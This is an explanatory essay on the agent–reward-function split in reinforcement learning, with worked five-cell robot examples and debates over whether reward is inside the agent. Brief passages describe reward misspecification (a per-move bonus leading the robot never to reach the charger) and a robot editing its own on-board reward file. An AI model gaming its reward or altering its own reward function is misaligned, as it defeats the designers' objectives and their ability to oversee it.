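# Agent and reward function in reinforcement learning: what the separation implies about what a machine wants

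## What are the agent and the reward function, and what passes between them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, which is a number it receives after each action. The system gets only a score for the action it took, not the correct action, whereas in supervised learning a person labels every training example with the correct answer. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to fly simulated gliders on rising air, and to decide which offer a bank's website shows to a customer.

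Reinforcement learning theory separates the *agent*, which chooses actions and learns from their results, from the *environment*, which is everything else. The environment includes the *reward function*, the rule that turns what happens into a number. Textbooks count the reward function as part of the environment even when a robot carries the circuit that computes it, because the agent must not be able to change it at will.

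In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike set out his "law of effect", the idea that satisfying results strengthen the behaviour they follow. The word "reinforcement" entered the study of animal learning with the 1927 English translation of Pavlov's book on conditioned reflexes. States and value functions come from optimal control, the engineering theory of steering a system to minimise a chosen measure of its behaviour, which Richard Bellman and others developed in the 1950s (Sutton and Barto 2018, *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook).

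### The cycle of interaction

At each time step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of the current situation, and picks an *action*. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a single number, the *reward signal*. The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* writes this exchange as the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂ and so on. It describes the environment's half with p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A problem with that property is a *Markov decision process*, the field's usual mathematical model.

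Many kinds of problem fit this form. For a vat of bacteria that produces a useful chemical, the actions might be target temperatures and stirring rates, the state might be a list of sensor readings, and the reward might be the rate of production. For a robot arm that moves objects, the actions might be motor voltages, and the reward might be 1 for each object placed, minus a small penalty for jerky motion. States and actions can be long lists, but the reward is always one number.

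The reward function is the rule, and the reward signal is the number that the rule yields at a given step. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that some texts treat the two as identical, while others treat the signal as limited and perhaps distorted information about a "true reward function" that represents the designers' real goals. It is safer to use "reward function" only for the rule that computes the number, and to call what the designers need the *designer's objective*.

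In the usual set-up, which Poole and Mackworth describe in their textbook section *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the agent starts out knowing only which states and actions exist, not the reward function. One of their examples is a small game with prizes that come and go, monsters that damage the player, and a repair station. The agent has 250 states, four actions and a stream of rewards, but no concept of damage. A visit to the repair station looks useless until the agent learns from the rewards alone that some states lead to worse scores than others.

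A single reward is a poor guide to action, since a move that pays nothing now may open the way to a large payment later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the *return*, the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 times as much if it arrives one step later, and 0.81 times as much if it arrives two steps later. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals can be expressed as maximising expected total reward.

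The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions in each situation, and the rule may involve chance. Its *value function* is its learned estimate of the return to expect from a situation. This estimate extends to the end of the task, whereas reward concerns what has just happened.

*Extrinsic reward* is given for the outcome of a particular task, such as reaching a charger. *Intrinsic reward* is given for activity that is useful across many tasks, such as encountering something new or improving predictions.

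### A robot in a row of five cells

A robot lives in a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 3 and can move one cell left or right at each step. Cell 1 holds a lamp and cell 5 holds a charger, and entering either cell ends the run, or *episode*. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

Working backwards from the charger gives the values of the three inner cells. Moving right from cell 4 earns 1 and ends the episode, so cell 4 is worth 1. The direct route from cell 3 earns 0 and then 1, and the second reward is multiplied by 0.9, so cell 3 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Cell 2 is one step further back, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

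That calculation took for granted that moving right is best. To check it, work out each move separately, as the reward it earns plus 0.9 times the value of the cell it leads to:

| Cell | Moving left | Moving right | Value of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the right-hand move has the highest value, and the value of the cell equals the value of its best move. This consistency condition is the *Bellman optimality equation*. When each move has only one possible result, the equation is v(s) = max over a of [r + γv(s′)], where r and s′ are the reward and the next state that action a produces.

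These are the values for a robot that always makes the best move. Values depend on the policy. For a robot that chooses each move by flipping a coin, the same three cells have values of only about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67, because it often ends up at the lamp.

The discount also gives the robot a higher score for reaching the charger sooner. At γ = 1, every inner cell would be worth 1, and a robot that wandered for an hour before charging would score as well as one that drove straight there. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes a similar exercise, in which a maze robot earns 1 for escaping, with no discount, and never gets any faster. A common alternative for mazes is to give the robot a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside.

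### One cycle of learning

A new robot has none of these numbers. Suppose it begins with a value of 0 for every cell and improves them by *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects each estimate by means of the estimate that comes one step after it. The rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the current estimate for the cell just left, s′ is the cell just entered, and α, the step size, sets how far each correction goes. The bracket is the *temporal-difference error*: what the robot has just received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected a moment ago. Let α be 0.5.

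In the first episode, the robot happens to move from cell 3 to 4 to 5. The first move earns a reward of 0, and cell 4's estimate is also 0, so the error is 0 and no estimate changes. The second move earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the estimate for cell 4 rises to 0.5.

In the second episode the robot takes the same route, and now the first move does produce a change, although it still pays nothing:

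1. The robot is in cell 3, where its estimate is 0.
2. It moves right. The environment puts it in cell 4 and returns a reward of 0.
3. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45.
4. The estimate for cell 3 becomes 0 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225.

The move out of cell 4 then raises that cell's estimate from 0.5 to 0.75. With more trips along this route, the two estimates approach 0.9 and 1. Reward at the charger has spread back to a move that earned none. This is how the method deals with the *credit assignment problem*, which is to find which earlier action deserves credit for a later result.

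The error changes the estimates, and the reward is only one term in it. Once the estimate for cell 4 has reached 1, driving onto the charger still gives a reward of 1, but the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the robot learns nothing. For this reason, Sutton and Barto distinguish the reward signal from the "reinforcement signal", the quantity that drives learning, which in temporal-difference methods is the error.

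To choose moves from cell estimates, the robot also needs a model of where each move leads and what reward it brings. *Q-learning*, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, avoids that requirement by storing one number for every pair of cell and move. The update has the same form, but uses the highest stored number for the next cell in place of V(s′). The robot usually takes the move with the higher number, but occasionally moves at random, since it might otherwise settle on the first route that produced any reward. As long as it keeps trying every move in every cell, its stored numbers approach those in the two middle columns of the table above.

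### Moving the reward to the lamp

Suppose we change one line of the reward function, so that entering cell 1 gives a reward of 1 and entering cell 5 gives 0. The learning code stays the same, with the same update, step size, discount and occasional random moves. A robot whose values start at zero now learns the mirror image of the earlier values, 1, 0.9 and 0.81 from left to right, and drives to the lamp.

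The whole difference between a robot that seeks the charger and one that seeks the lamp comes from the reward function. The room is unchanged, and the learning code contains no reference to a charger, a lamp or a direction. This is why people say that the reward function supplies the goal and the agent supplies the competence.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, give a practical argument for building machines this way. If the designer builds the goal into an agent, the agent is stuck with that goal. Most learners, including dogs and cats, can't understand a goal explained in words. Legg and Hutter therefore add a channel that carries a single number for how good the present situation is. The agent's goal is always to get as much reward as possible, but the designer can make anything trigger the reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement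 Learning* (2024) makes the related point that a user-specified reward function gives a precise objective without an expert having to label the right output for every data point.

Some researchers build the division into their definitions. For goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where one agent trains on many tasks, *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) defines a goal as a parameter of the reward function and a skill as a policy given a goal. For the five-cell robot, the parameter would be the number of the cell that gives the reward, and driving left and driving right would be two skills.

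The best behaviour depends on the discount factor as well as the reward function, so the slogan is only a good first approximation. Suppose the lamp gives a reward of 0.5, the charger gives 1, and the robot is in cell 2. At a discount factor of 0.9, the charger is worth 0.81 from there, so the robot should pass up the lamp and go right. With the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5, the charger is worth only 0.25, so the robot should go left. Legg and Hutter face this problem when they rank agents, because an agent that does better in the short run can do worse later. They drop the separate discount and require that an environment's rewards sum to no more than 1, so that the rewards already include the preference for early or late reward.

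The learning rule can also make two agents with the same reward function behave differently. Sutton and Barto compare two rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, on a grid with a cliff along one edge, where each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. Both learners make a random move one time in ten. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge, and its random moves sometimes send it off the cliff. Sarsa counts those random moves in its estimates, so it settles on a longer path away from the cliff and collects more reward during training. If the random moves faded out over time, both would end up on the short path.

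The robot that has learned to reach the charger is not competent to reach the lamp. When the reward function changes, the robot keeps its capacity to learn but has to learn the numbers again.

### Four things called "the goal"

The robot's "goal" could refer to at least four things. It could be the reward function, "1 for entering cell 5", or the learned values, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which are stored in the robot's memory and determine its moves. It could also be the behaviour an onlooker sees, which is driving right, or what the designer intended, which was presumably a charged battery. In the original example, all four correspond to reaching the charger, so it is natural to use one word for them, but small changes to the example can make them differ.

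If the reward is moved from the charger to the lamp after a Q-learning robot is fully trained, the reward function now rewards reaching cell 1, but the learned values still favour cell 5, so the robot drives to the charger as before. There it receives 0 where it expected 1, and the error of −1 lowers the stored value of moving right in cell 4 from 1 to 0.5. That is below the 0.81 for moving left, so on its next visit to cell 4 the robot turns back. It will learn nothing about the lamp until one of its random moves takes it there. Until then, the answer to "what is it after?" depends on whether one looks at the reward function or at the robot.

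Behaviour is a weak guide to the reward function behind it. The machine drives right whether the charger gives a reward of 1, 2 or 100, and it would do the same under a fixed program with no reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives two reward functions for the task of balancing a pole on a cart: 1 for every step that the pole stays up, or −1 for each fall, with later falls discounted. Under either one, the best policy is to keep the pole up for as long as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* methods estimate an expert's reward from the expert's behaviour, but Sutton and Barto note that they cannot recover it exactly, because one policy can be optimal under many reward functions. A function that gives the same reward for every action in every state is consistent with any behaviour.

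The designer's objective is the easiest to separate from the rest, because it appears nowhere in the machine. If somebody unplugs the charger, entering cell 5 still gives a reward of 1, the learned values don't change, and the robot drives right until its battery runs flat. Extra rewards meant as encouragement can do more damage. The textbook's example is a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. In the row of cells, suppose the designer adds 1 to the reward for every move to keep the robot active. Driving from cell 3 straight to the charger now gives a return of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Shuttling between the inner cells forever gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the best policy under the new reward function is never to reach the charger.

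## Why is the reward placed outside the agent, and would moving it inside change anything?

Sutton and Barto count the reward function as part of the environment even when it is built into a robot. Some researchers object that a room contains only objects and positions, and that rewards arise in the learner. If the reward is a fixed function of what the learner observes and does, the machine learns the same behaviour under either description. The placement matters when the reward depends on something the learner can't observe, when the learner can alter the reward function, or when the reward function is itself learned.

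### What the agent cannot change at will

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This usually puts the boundary between agent and environment inside the body. A robot's motors, joints and sensors are outside the agent, and so are an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs.

One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The learning agent decides only whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge. The state is the battery level, high or low. The reward is 1 for each can, and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot. The battery, the gripper and the navigation software are on board, but they count as environment because the agent can influence them only by choosing what to do next.

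The reward function also has to be outside the agent because it defines the task. If the five-cell robot could set its reward to any number, driving to the charger would be no better than standing still, and there would be nothing to learn. The robot affects its reward by choosing where to drive, but it can't change the reward arbitrarily. For example, it can't drive to cell 2 and make the reward there 1.

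Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of what the agent controls, so the agent can know about things that lie outside it. An agent may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions and still face a hard problem, just as a person can know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. Giving the robot a copy of the rule "1 for entering cell 5" does not move the reward function into the agent, because the robot still has no control over the rule.

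The boundary also depends on the problem. In one of the chapter's exercises, a driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the torques where the tyres meet the road, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. Choosing the states, actions and rewards determines the boundary. A complicated robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary. If one agent picks destinations and another controls the motors, the chosen destination is part of the state that the motor-control agent receives.

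### A critic inside the organism

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, so it is easy to take the agent for a whole animal and the environment for the animal's surroundings. Barto and Şimşek (2005), in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, redrew the diagram to correct this. They split the environment into an external part, which is the world beyond the body, and an internal part, which contains the *critic*, the component that computes the reward signal. Signals then travel as follows:

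- The external environment sends sensations to the internal environment.
- The internal environment sends states and rewards to the agent.
- The agent sends decisions to the internal environment.
- The internal environment turns those decisions into actions on the external environment.

Barto and Şimşek use "organism" for the agent and the internal environment together, so the agent is only part of the organism. An animal's critic is in its head and draws on the senses, memory, and internal conditions such as blood sugar and body temperature. A pat on the head is a stimulus that the internal environment converts into reward. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the same diagram and gives the example of a child who mistakes a parent's praise for criticism and therefore receives a negative reward.

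Engineers also build robots this way. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), the robot has an internal environment that monitors variables such as battery level and mission time. This environment generates a signal that grows with any shortfall, and the signal contributes to the rewards the robot learns from.

Because Barto and Şimşek only added detail to the standard diagram, they conclude that the standard theory already covers reward from inside the organism. In their version all reward comes from inside, so they need some other way to tell "intrinsic" reward from "extrinsic". (Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when an animal or person does it for its own sake.)

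Later work keeps the diagram but sometimes changes the labels. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the internal environment as part of the agent's decision-making system, and *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) puts the critic in "the internal part of the agent". Both papers use "agent" for what Barto and Şimşek call the organism. People who agree about where every component is can therefore disagree about whether the reward is inside the agent.

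### Goldberg's objection

Yoav Goldberg, who works on natural language processing, objected to the standard picture in a note that circulated around the end of 2025. In his view, the world only changes state, and the learner turns the change into reward. For example, two people may play the same video game, one trying to finish as fast as possible and the other trying to finish without killing anyone. Shooting a guard may be progress for the first player and a failure for the second, although the game responds to both in the same way.

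The blogger tarun360, in *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, agrees with Goldberg and adds an argument from perception. No animal has direct access to the world. Its brain has to infer what is out there from nerve impulses, and it constructs colour, for example, from incoming light. tarun360 concludes that reward must also be an inference, so the reward mechanism belongs in the agent.

Ten years earlier, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) made a similar criticism, in *Open Ended Intelligence*, of the model behind Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. They argued that an environment does not "give" rewards, and that some of its states are just more favourable than others, relative to the agent's goals and current internal condition. The model therefore assumes an agent that already has goals, and leaves out how those goals form.

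Sutton and Barto tell readers that the reward signal is "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023) concludes from this that reward originates with the person who set the problem, rather than with the agent or the environment.

Goldberg has a point, since the game alone does not determine what counts as reward for the two players. The standard formalism allows for this by treating the players as facing two decision problems with the same states and transitions but different reward functions. The charger-seeking and lamp-seeking robots differed in the same way. This uses the word "environment" oddly, since two people playing identical games are then in different environments. Barto and Şimşek's diagram gives a more natural description, in which the players share an external environment but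 have different critics.

The argument from perception shows less than tarun360 claims, only that the organism computes its own reward, which Sutton and Barto accept. They place the reward outside the agent because the part that chooses actions can't set it at will. That could also be true of a reward computed in the brain; for example, a person who burns a hand can't decide to find it pleasant.

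Some of the disagreement probably comes from different interests. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, cognitive scientists use "reinforcement learning" for the way animals learn to make choices, while in artificial intelligence it refers to a class of learning problems and the algorithms that solve them. Someone who sets a problem for an algorithm has to supply the reward function, whereas someone who studies animals has to explain it as part of the animal.

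### Why the placement usually makes no difference

Separating the reward from the rest of the environment helps test whether the dispute has practical consequences. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) defines the two separately. The environment takes the history so far and the latest action, and returns only an observation. A reward function turns the history and action into a number, and this function may come from either the environment or the agent.

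Let h be the history of observations and actions, a the latest action, and o′ the observation that follows. Suppose the reward is r = f(h, a, o′), where f never changes, and that two robots have the same learning code and starting estimates. For the "outside" robot, a computer in the room computes f and transmits the result. The "inside" robot receives only o′ and computes f on board.

If the two robots have had identical experiences up to some step and have identical estimates, they have the same policy, so they choose the same action, provided that any random choices also come out the same. The environment responds with the same observation. Both rewards come from applying f to the same three things, so they are equal. The learning rule uses only the estimates, observations, actions and rewards, so it makes the same correction in both robots, and they are still identical one step later.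 Since they started out identical, they remain so throughout training and end with the same policy. If their random choices differ, the individual runs differ, but each possible run has the same probability for both robots.

In symbols, the chance of receiving o′ and r together is

P(o′, r | h, a) = P(o′ | h, a) if r = f(h, a, o′), and 0 otherwise.

The reward adds no randomness or information beyond what o′ already contains. In the five-cell example, the robot's first arrival at the charger raises the estimate for cell 4 from 0 to 0.5, whether the charger sends the robot a 1 by radio or the robot reads "cell 5" off the floor and looks up the 1 in its own memory.

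An on-board reward function could be more useful, because the robot could consult it about moves it hasn't made. After someone moved the reward to the lamp, the trained robot could learn nothing about the change until it happened to go there. A robot that had a map and could read the new reward function would drive to the lamp immediately. But it would be using a different learning method, one that plans, and it could do the same with a printed copy of a reward function kept elsewhere. The advantage comes from knowing the function, and as Sutton and Barto say, knowledge does not determine the boundary between agent and environment.

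### When the placement does make a difference

The argument fails if the reward depends on something the learner can't observe. Suppose the charger has power only half the time, and the robot can see which cell it is in but not whether the power is on. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 when the power is on and 0 when it is off. The lamp in cell 1 always gives 0.7. A meter in the charger can compute this reward correctly, but the robot learns only that cell 5 gives 0.5 on average. From cell 3, going right is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and going left 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the robot learns to go to the lamp.

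An on-board reward function can use only the cell number. If it gives 1 for every arrival at cell 5, going right seems to be worth 0.9, and the robot learns to go to the charger. The two placements now produce different data and different behaviour, because the reward from the meter carried information that the robot's other sensors did not. Giving the robot a power sensor would let it compute the correct reward on board and make the two placements equivalent again.

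The argument also assumes that f stays fixed, which may not hold if the agent can alter its reward function. Sutton and Barto's rule places the function beyond the agent's control by definition, but the definition doesn't prevent a robot from editing a file on its own disk. If some sequence of actions can edit that file, a robot with an on-board reward function may end up with a different one, while a robot whose reward arrives from a locked computer keeps the original. Physical location matters in this case because it affects what the robot's actions can change.

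Learning the reward function causes trouble of a different kind. Li and colleagues study systems that train a reward model and a policy at the same time. In one of their tasks, the policy moves a small window over a cluttered image, and the reward model tries to recognise the digit hidden there. The reward is

r = log q(y | τ) − log p(y),

where y is the correct digit, τ is what the window has revealed, p(y) is the digit's probability beforehand, and q is the probability that the reward model gives it afterwards. If all ten digits are equally likely and a trained model gives the right one a probability of 0.5, the reward is log 5, or about 1.6. An untrained model may still give it 0.1. The reward is then 0, even if the window has found the digit and displays it clearly.

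Early in training, the policy therefore gets little credit for looking in the right place, and the reward model learns from poor views, so each slows the other's learning. To measure the damage, Li and colleagues replaced the learning reward model with a fixed copy from a system that had finished training. The policy then learned faster and reached higher accuracy. Both reward models occupied the same place in the system, so the harm came from the reward model's immaturity and not from its being internal. Li and colleagues also reduced the harm without moving the reward model, by using a reward formula that is less sensitive to the model's errors.

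*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that when intrinsic rewards change over time, the agent generally can't find an optimal *stationary* policy, meaning a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. Suppose the five-cell robot gets a reward of 1 the first time it enters any cell and nothing for returning. No fixed instruction for cell 3 will always be best, because the robot should go right if it has visited cell 2 but not cell 4, and left if it has visited cell 4 but not cell 2.

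In this simple case, the problem can be fixed by including a list of visited cells in the state. The reward is then a fixed function of what the robot observes, and it no longer matters where the reward is computed. This fix is harder to apply to a learned reward model, which may have millions of changing parameters that the policy never receives as input.

### What else depends on the boundary

Moving the boundary can change which theoretical claims are true of a machine, even when it doesn't change the machine's behaviour. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, starts from programs that play Atari games, which usually shrink the screen image before they process it. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. Many learning algorithms behave identically either way, as long as they represent their estimates in the same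 way. But the optimal value function, which gives the best return achievable from each state, generally differs because the states differ.

Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B. The only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell A from B, so it predicts 0.5. If the boundary makes A and B separate states, their true values are 1 and 0, and the prediction is wrong in both. If the boundary runs closer to the learner, they form a single state with a random reward, and 0.5 is correct. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the second description but only −0.5 under the first, although the learner earns 0.5 on average under both.

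The optimal policy can change with the boundary as well. An expert who can tell A from B may act in ways that a learner who can't is unable to copy, and Jiang proves that in extreme cases the expert's demonstrations are useless to the learner. But the expected return of a given policy from the start of the task does not depend on the boundary, since one can measure it by running the policy and adding up the rewards. Jiang's examples move the processing of observations, not the reward function, but they also imply that calling a machine "optimal for its reward" requires specifying which information counts as available to it.

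Memory can also lie outside the agent. At UMass Amherst's *First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* in May 2026, John Martin argued that an agent can use its environment as a memory, and that the boundary is "more porous than typically assumed", at least in this respect. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the talk, defines an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. For example, a reader who finds a folded page corner can be sure of having seen that page unfolded. The paper proves that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be dropped without losing information about what comes next.

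Martin and colleagues tested the idea with simulated agents looking for a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. In some runs the shortest path to the goal was visible on the ground. When the path was visible, a simple Q-learning agent with 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. This is good evidence that features of the environment can replace internal capacity. It is weaker evidence about memory, because a marked shortest path also shows the agent where to go. Paths of other shapes helped only in some cases. The paper also includes an experiment in which the path forms during the run, which is closer to the footprints and breadcrumbs Martin has in mind.

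Under Sutton and Barto's rule, a trail of footprints is still part of the environment, because the agent can change it only by walking. But a description of how the agent solves its task would be incomplete without the trail, so what the agent uses to choose its actions can extend beyond the limit of its control.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on choices that the observer makes. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and biology. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition requires a prior decision:

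- For the boundary, one has to decide what to include. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- For the source of action, the answer depends on which variables appear in the causal model. One reasonable choice may reveal an agent where another does not.
- For the goal, one needs a principle that excludes trivial cases. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves as if its goal were 20°, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to roll downhill.
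- For adaptation, one has to decide what counts as a change. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but it always gives the same output for the same input.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such decisions a *reference frame*. They describe their argument as philosophical and leave a proof and a mathematical definition of frames to future work. According to Sensorimotor AI's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* (2026), Abel made the same point about the field's foundations in a later talk, comparing "agency" today to "computation" before Turing, a word that everyone used but nobody had defined precisely.

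The paper repeatedly calls the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Its discussion mentions one way to choose, which is to prefer the frames that best predict and explain what the system does. Treating a rock as an agent adds nothing to ordinary mechanics, but knowing that a robot has learned to reach the charger lets one predict which way it will turn from any cell in the row. However, more than one boundary may predict the behavior equally well. If the agent is only the part that learns and chooses, the reward comes from outside and the natural description of the goal is "more reward". If the agent also includes the critic, the natural description is "reach the charger". Both descriptions predict that the robot will drive right.

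## Do extrinsic and intrinsic reward correspond to outside and inside the agent?

No, the difference is whether a reward serves one task or many, and a program can compute either kind inside or outside the agent. The charger-seeking robot's reward is still extrinsic if the robot computes it on board. If a remote server counts the robot's visits to each cell and sends back a bonus for new ones, the robot receives an intrinsic reward from outside. Location couldn't separate the two in animals either, since Barto and Şimşek's diagram shows all reward coming from inside the animal.

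### Four distinctions in one pair of words

Someone who calls a reward "intrinsic" may be answering any of these questions:

- Where does the reward signal arise, inside the learner's body or software or outside it?
- What is the reward about, one task or many?
- Is it built in or learned? Psychologists call a reward *primary* if it works without any learning, and *secondary* if the animal came to value it because it predicts a primary one.
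- Who chose it?

The answers vary independently, as four familiar rewards show:

| Reward | Where the signal arises | What it is about | Built in or learned | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, for a hungry rat | The rat's brain | One outcome, eating | Mostly built in | Evolution, though an experimenter may decide when food appears |
| Praise, for a child | The child's brain | Usually one piece of behaviour | Probably some of each | A parent decides when to give it |
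| Score, for a game-playing program | The game software | One game | Built in | An engineer, who borrows it from the game's author |
| Novelty bonus, for the same program | The learner's own software | Any game | Built in | An engineer |

*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) adopts the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's distinction between rewards and reward signals. For Schultz, rewards are objects or events that make us come back for more, while reward signals are what reward neurons in the brain produce. Praise is hard to classify as internal or external without this distinction, because a parent's "well done" is an event outside the child, while the reward signal arises inside the child.

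The reward from food also depends on both the animal's internal state and its surroundings. Barto describes a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer, who trained hungry rats to run down an alley to food and then tested some of them when they were no longer hungry. These rats immediately ran more slowly, before they could learn that food was now less rewarding. Curiosity also depends on both, since a monkey that enjoys solving puzzles needs a puzzle to solve. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from such cases that the line between internal and external environment does not help distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward.

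One reason people confuse the two is that novelty and surprise depend on what the learner already knows, and that knowledge is inside the learner. Barto therefore expects the internal environment to play a larger, or at least different, part in intrinsic reward than in extrinsic reward. But this is a tendency, with exceptions in both directions. For example, a language model that grades its own answers to mathematics questions gets a reward that is computed internally but is specific to one kind of task.

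The learner never appears in the last column of the table. An engineer installs a novelty bonus the same way as a game score, so a machine with intrinsic reward has not chosen its own goals. A reader who takes "intrinsic" to mean "its own" will credit a curious robot with more independence than its design gives it.

### Monkeys, rats and the drive theory

The psychologists' evidence mainly concerns whether curiosity is built in or learned. In the 1940s the dominant account of motivation was the drive theory of the American psychologist Clark Hull. It held that bodily deficits produce *primary drives* such as hunger and thirst, and that any behaviour that reduces a drive becomes stronger. Anything that regularly accompanies this reduction also becomes rewarding, through secondary reinforcement. On this theory, all behaviour serves bodily needs, directly or through learned associations, so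 an animal explores only because exploring has led to food, safety or a mate.

In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles with no food or other explicit reward. He called what moved them "intrinsic motivation", apparently the first use of the term. In a related experiment, Harlow, Harlow and Meyer found that monkeys learned to unlatch a complex puzzle without error, again with no reward except handling it.

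In other experiments, rats crossed an electrified grid to reach new places, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating. Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre (2013), in *Phasic dopamine as a prediction error of intrinsic and extrinsic reinforcements*, also report that experimenters can train an animal to repeat an action by following the action with a stimulus unrelated to biological reward.

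A defender of Hull could reply that all these animals had learned to associate exploration with food. Singh and colleagues give two reasons why most psychologists rejected that reply. First, children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little time to form the association. Second, a secondary reward loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding without that pairing. The second reason seems stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing how much a baby has learned.

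Some psychologists tried to save drive theory by adding drives for curiosity, manipulation and activity. Robert White objected in 1959 that these would hardly be drives in Hull's sense, because they correspond to no bodily deficit and no final act satisfies them as eating satisfies hunger. An increase in such a "drive" can also be rewarding, as when an animal seeks out something new. White proposed instead a general urge towards *competence*, the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings, which operates when no bodily need is urgent.

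Daniel Berlyne suggested that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity make a thing interesting. He thought that moderate levels please most, because too much novelty becomes unpleasant. Dember, Earl and Paradise tested a similar idea in 1957 with a runway in the shape of a figure eight. One loop had horizontal stripes, which look much the same to a moving rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which flicker past. Rats that first preferred the horizontal loop often switched to the vertical one, but rats rarely switched the other way. When the choice was between horizontal stripes and plain walls, they shifted towards the stripes, so vertical lines had no special appeal. Dember and Earl proposed that animals prefer things slightly more complex than what they are used to, and that the preferred level rises as they learn.

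The value function is reinforcement learning's counterpart to secondary reward. For the five-cell robot, cell 4 became a secondary reward once it predicted the charger. If the psychologists are right, curiosity is not a secondary reward, so Singh and colleagues treat intrinsic reward as primary and build it into the reward function. The value function can then learn to predict it like any other reward, so a corridor that leads to unexplored rooms gains value too.

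Here, "built in" describes the reward function, not the reward signal, because the size of a novelty bonus depends on where the robot has been.

### One problem or many

Barto and Şimşek distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic reward by its purpose. They call reward extrinsic when it comes from a *problem-specific* function, which an engineer designs so that the system will learn a task such as playing backgammon or dispatching lifts. They call it intrinsic when it comes from a *problem-independent* function, which is meant to help with a wide class of problems by encouraging exploration, model building, or hypothesis testing.

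A practical test is to change the task and see which lines of code need rewriting. If the designer wants the robot to go to the lamp instead of the charger, "1 for entering cell 5" must be replaced, but "1 for the first visit to any cell" can stay. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper with the same main title, start by complaining that engineers make a new reward function for each problem, whereas an animal's motivational system serves it for every problem it meets.

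Food is hard to classify by the criterion. Eating is a specific outcome, and psychologists treat it as the standard extrinsic reward, but an animal needs to eat whatever else it is doing. Similarly, a reward for recharging would help a robot in almost any job. Barto later stopped looking for a sharp boundary and came to see extrinsic and intrinsic reward as ends of a continuum.

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* reports a definition that classifies food rewards better. An activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, whatever those stimuli mean. A novelty bonus compares the present observation with earlier ones, so it would work equally well if somebody relabelled every object in the room. A recharging reward would stop working, because it depends on one particular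 reading being the battery level. By this definition recharging is extrinsic, however many tasks it helps with. The drawback is that the definition leaves out usefulness, which was the reason for wanting intrinsic reward.

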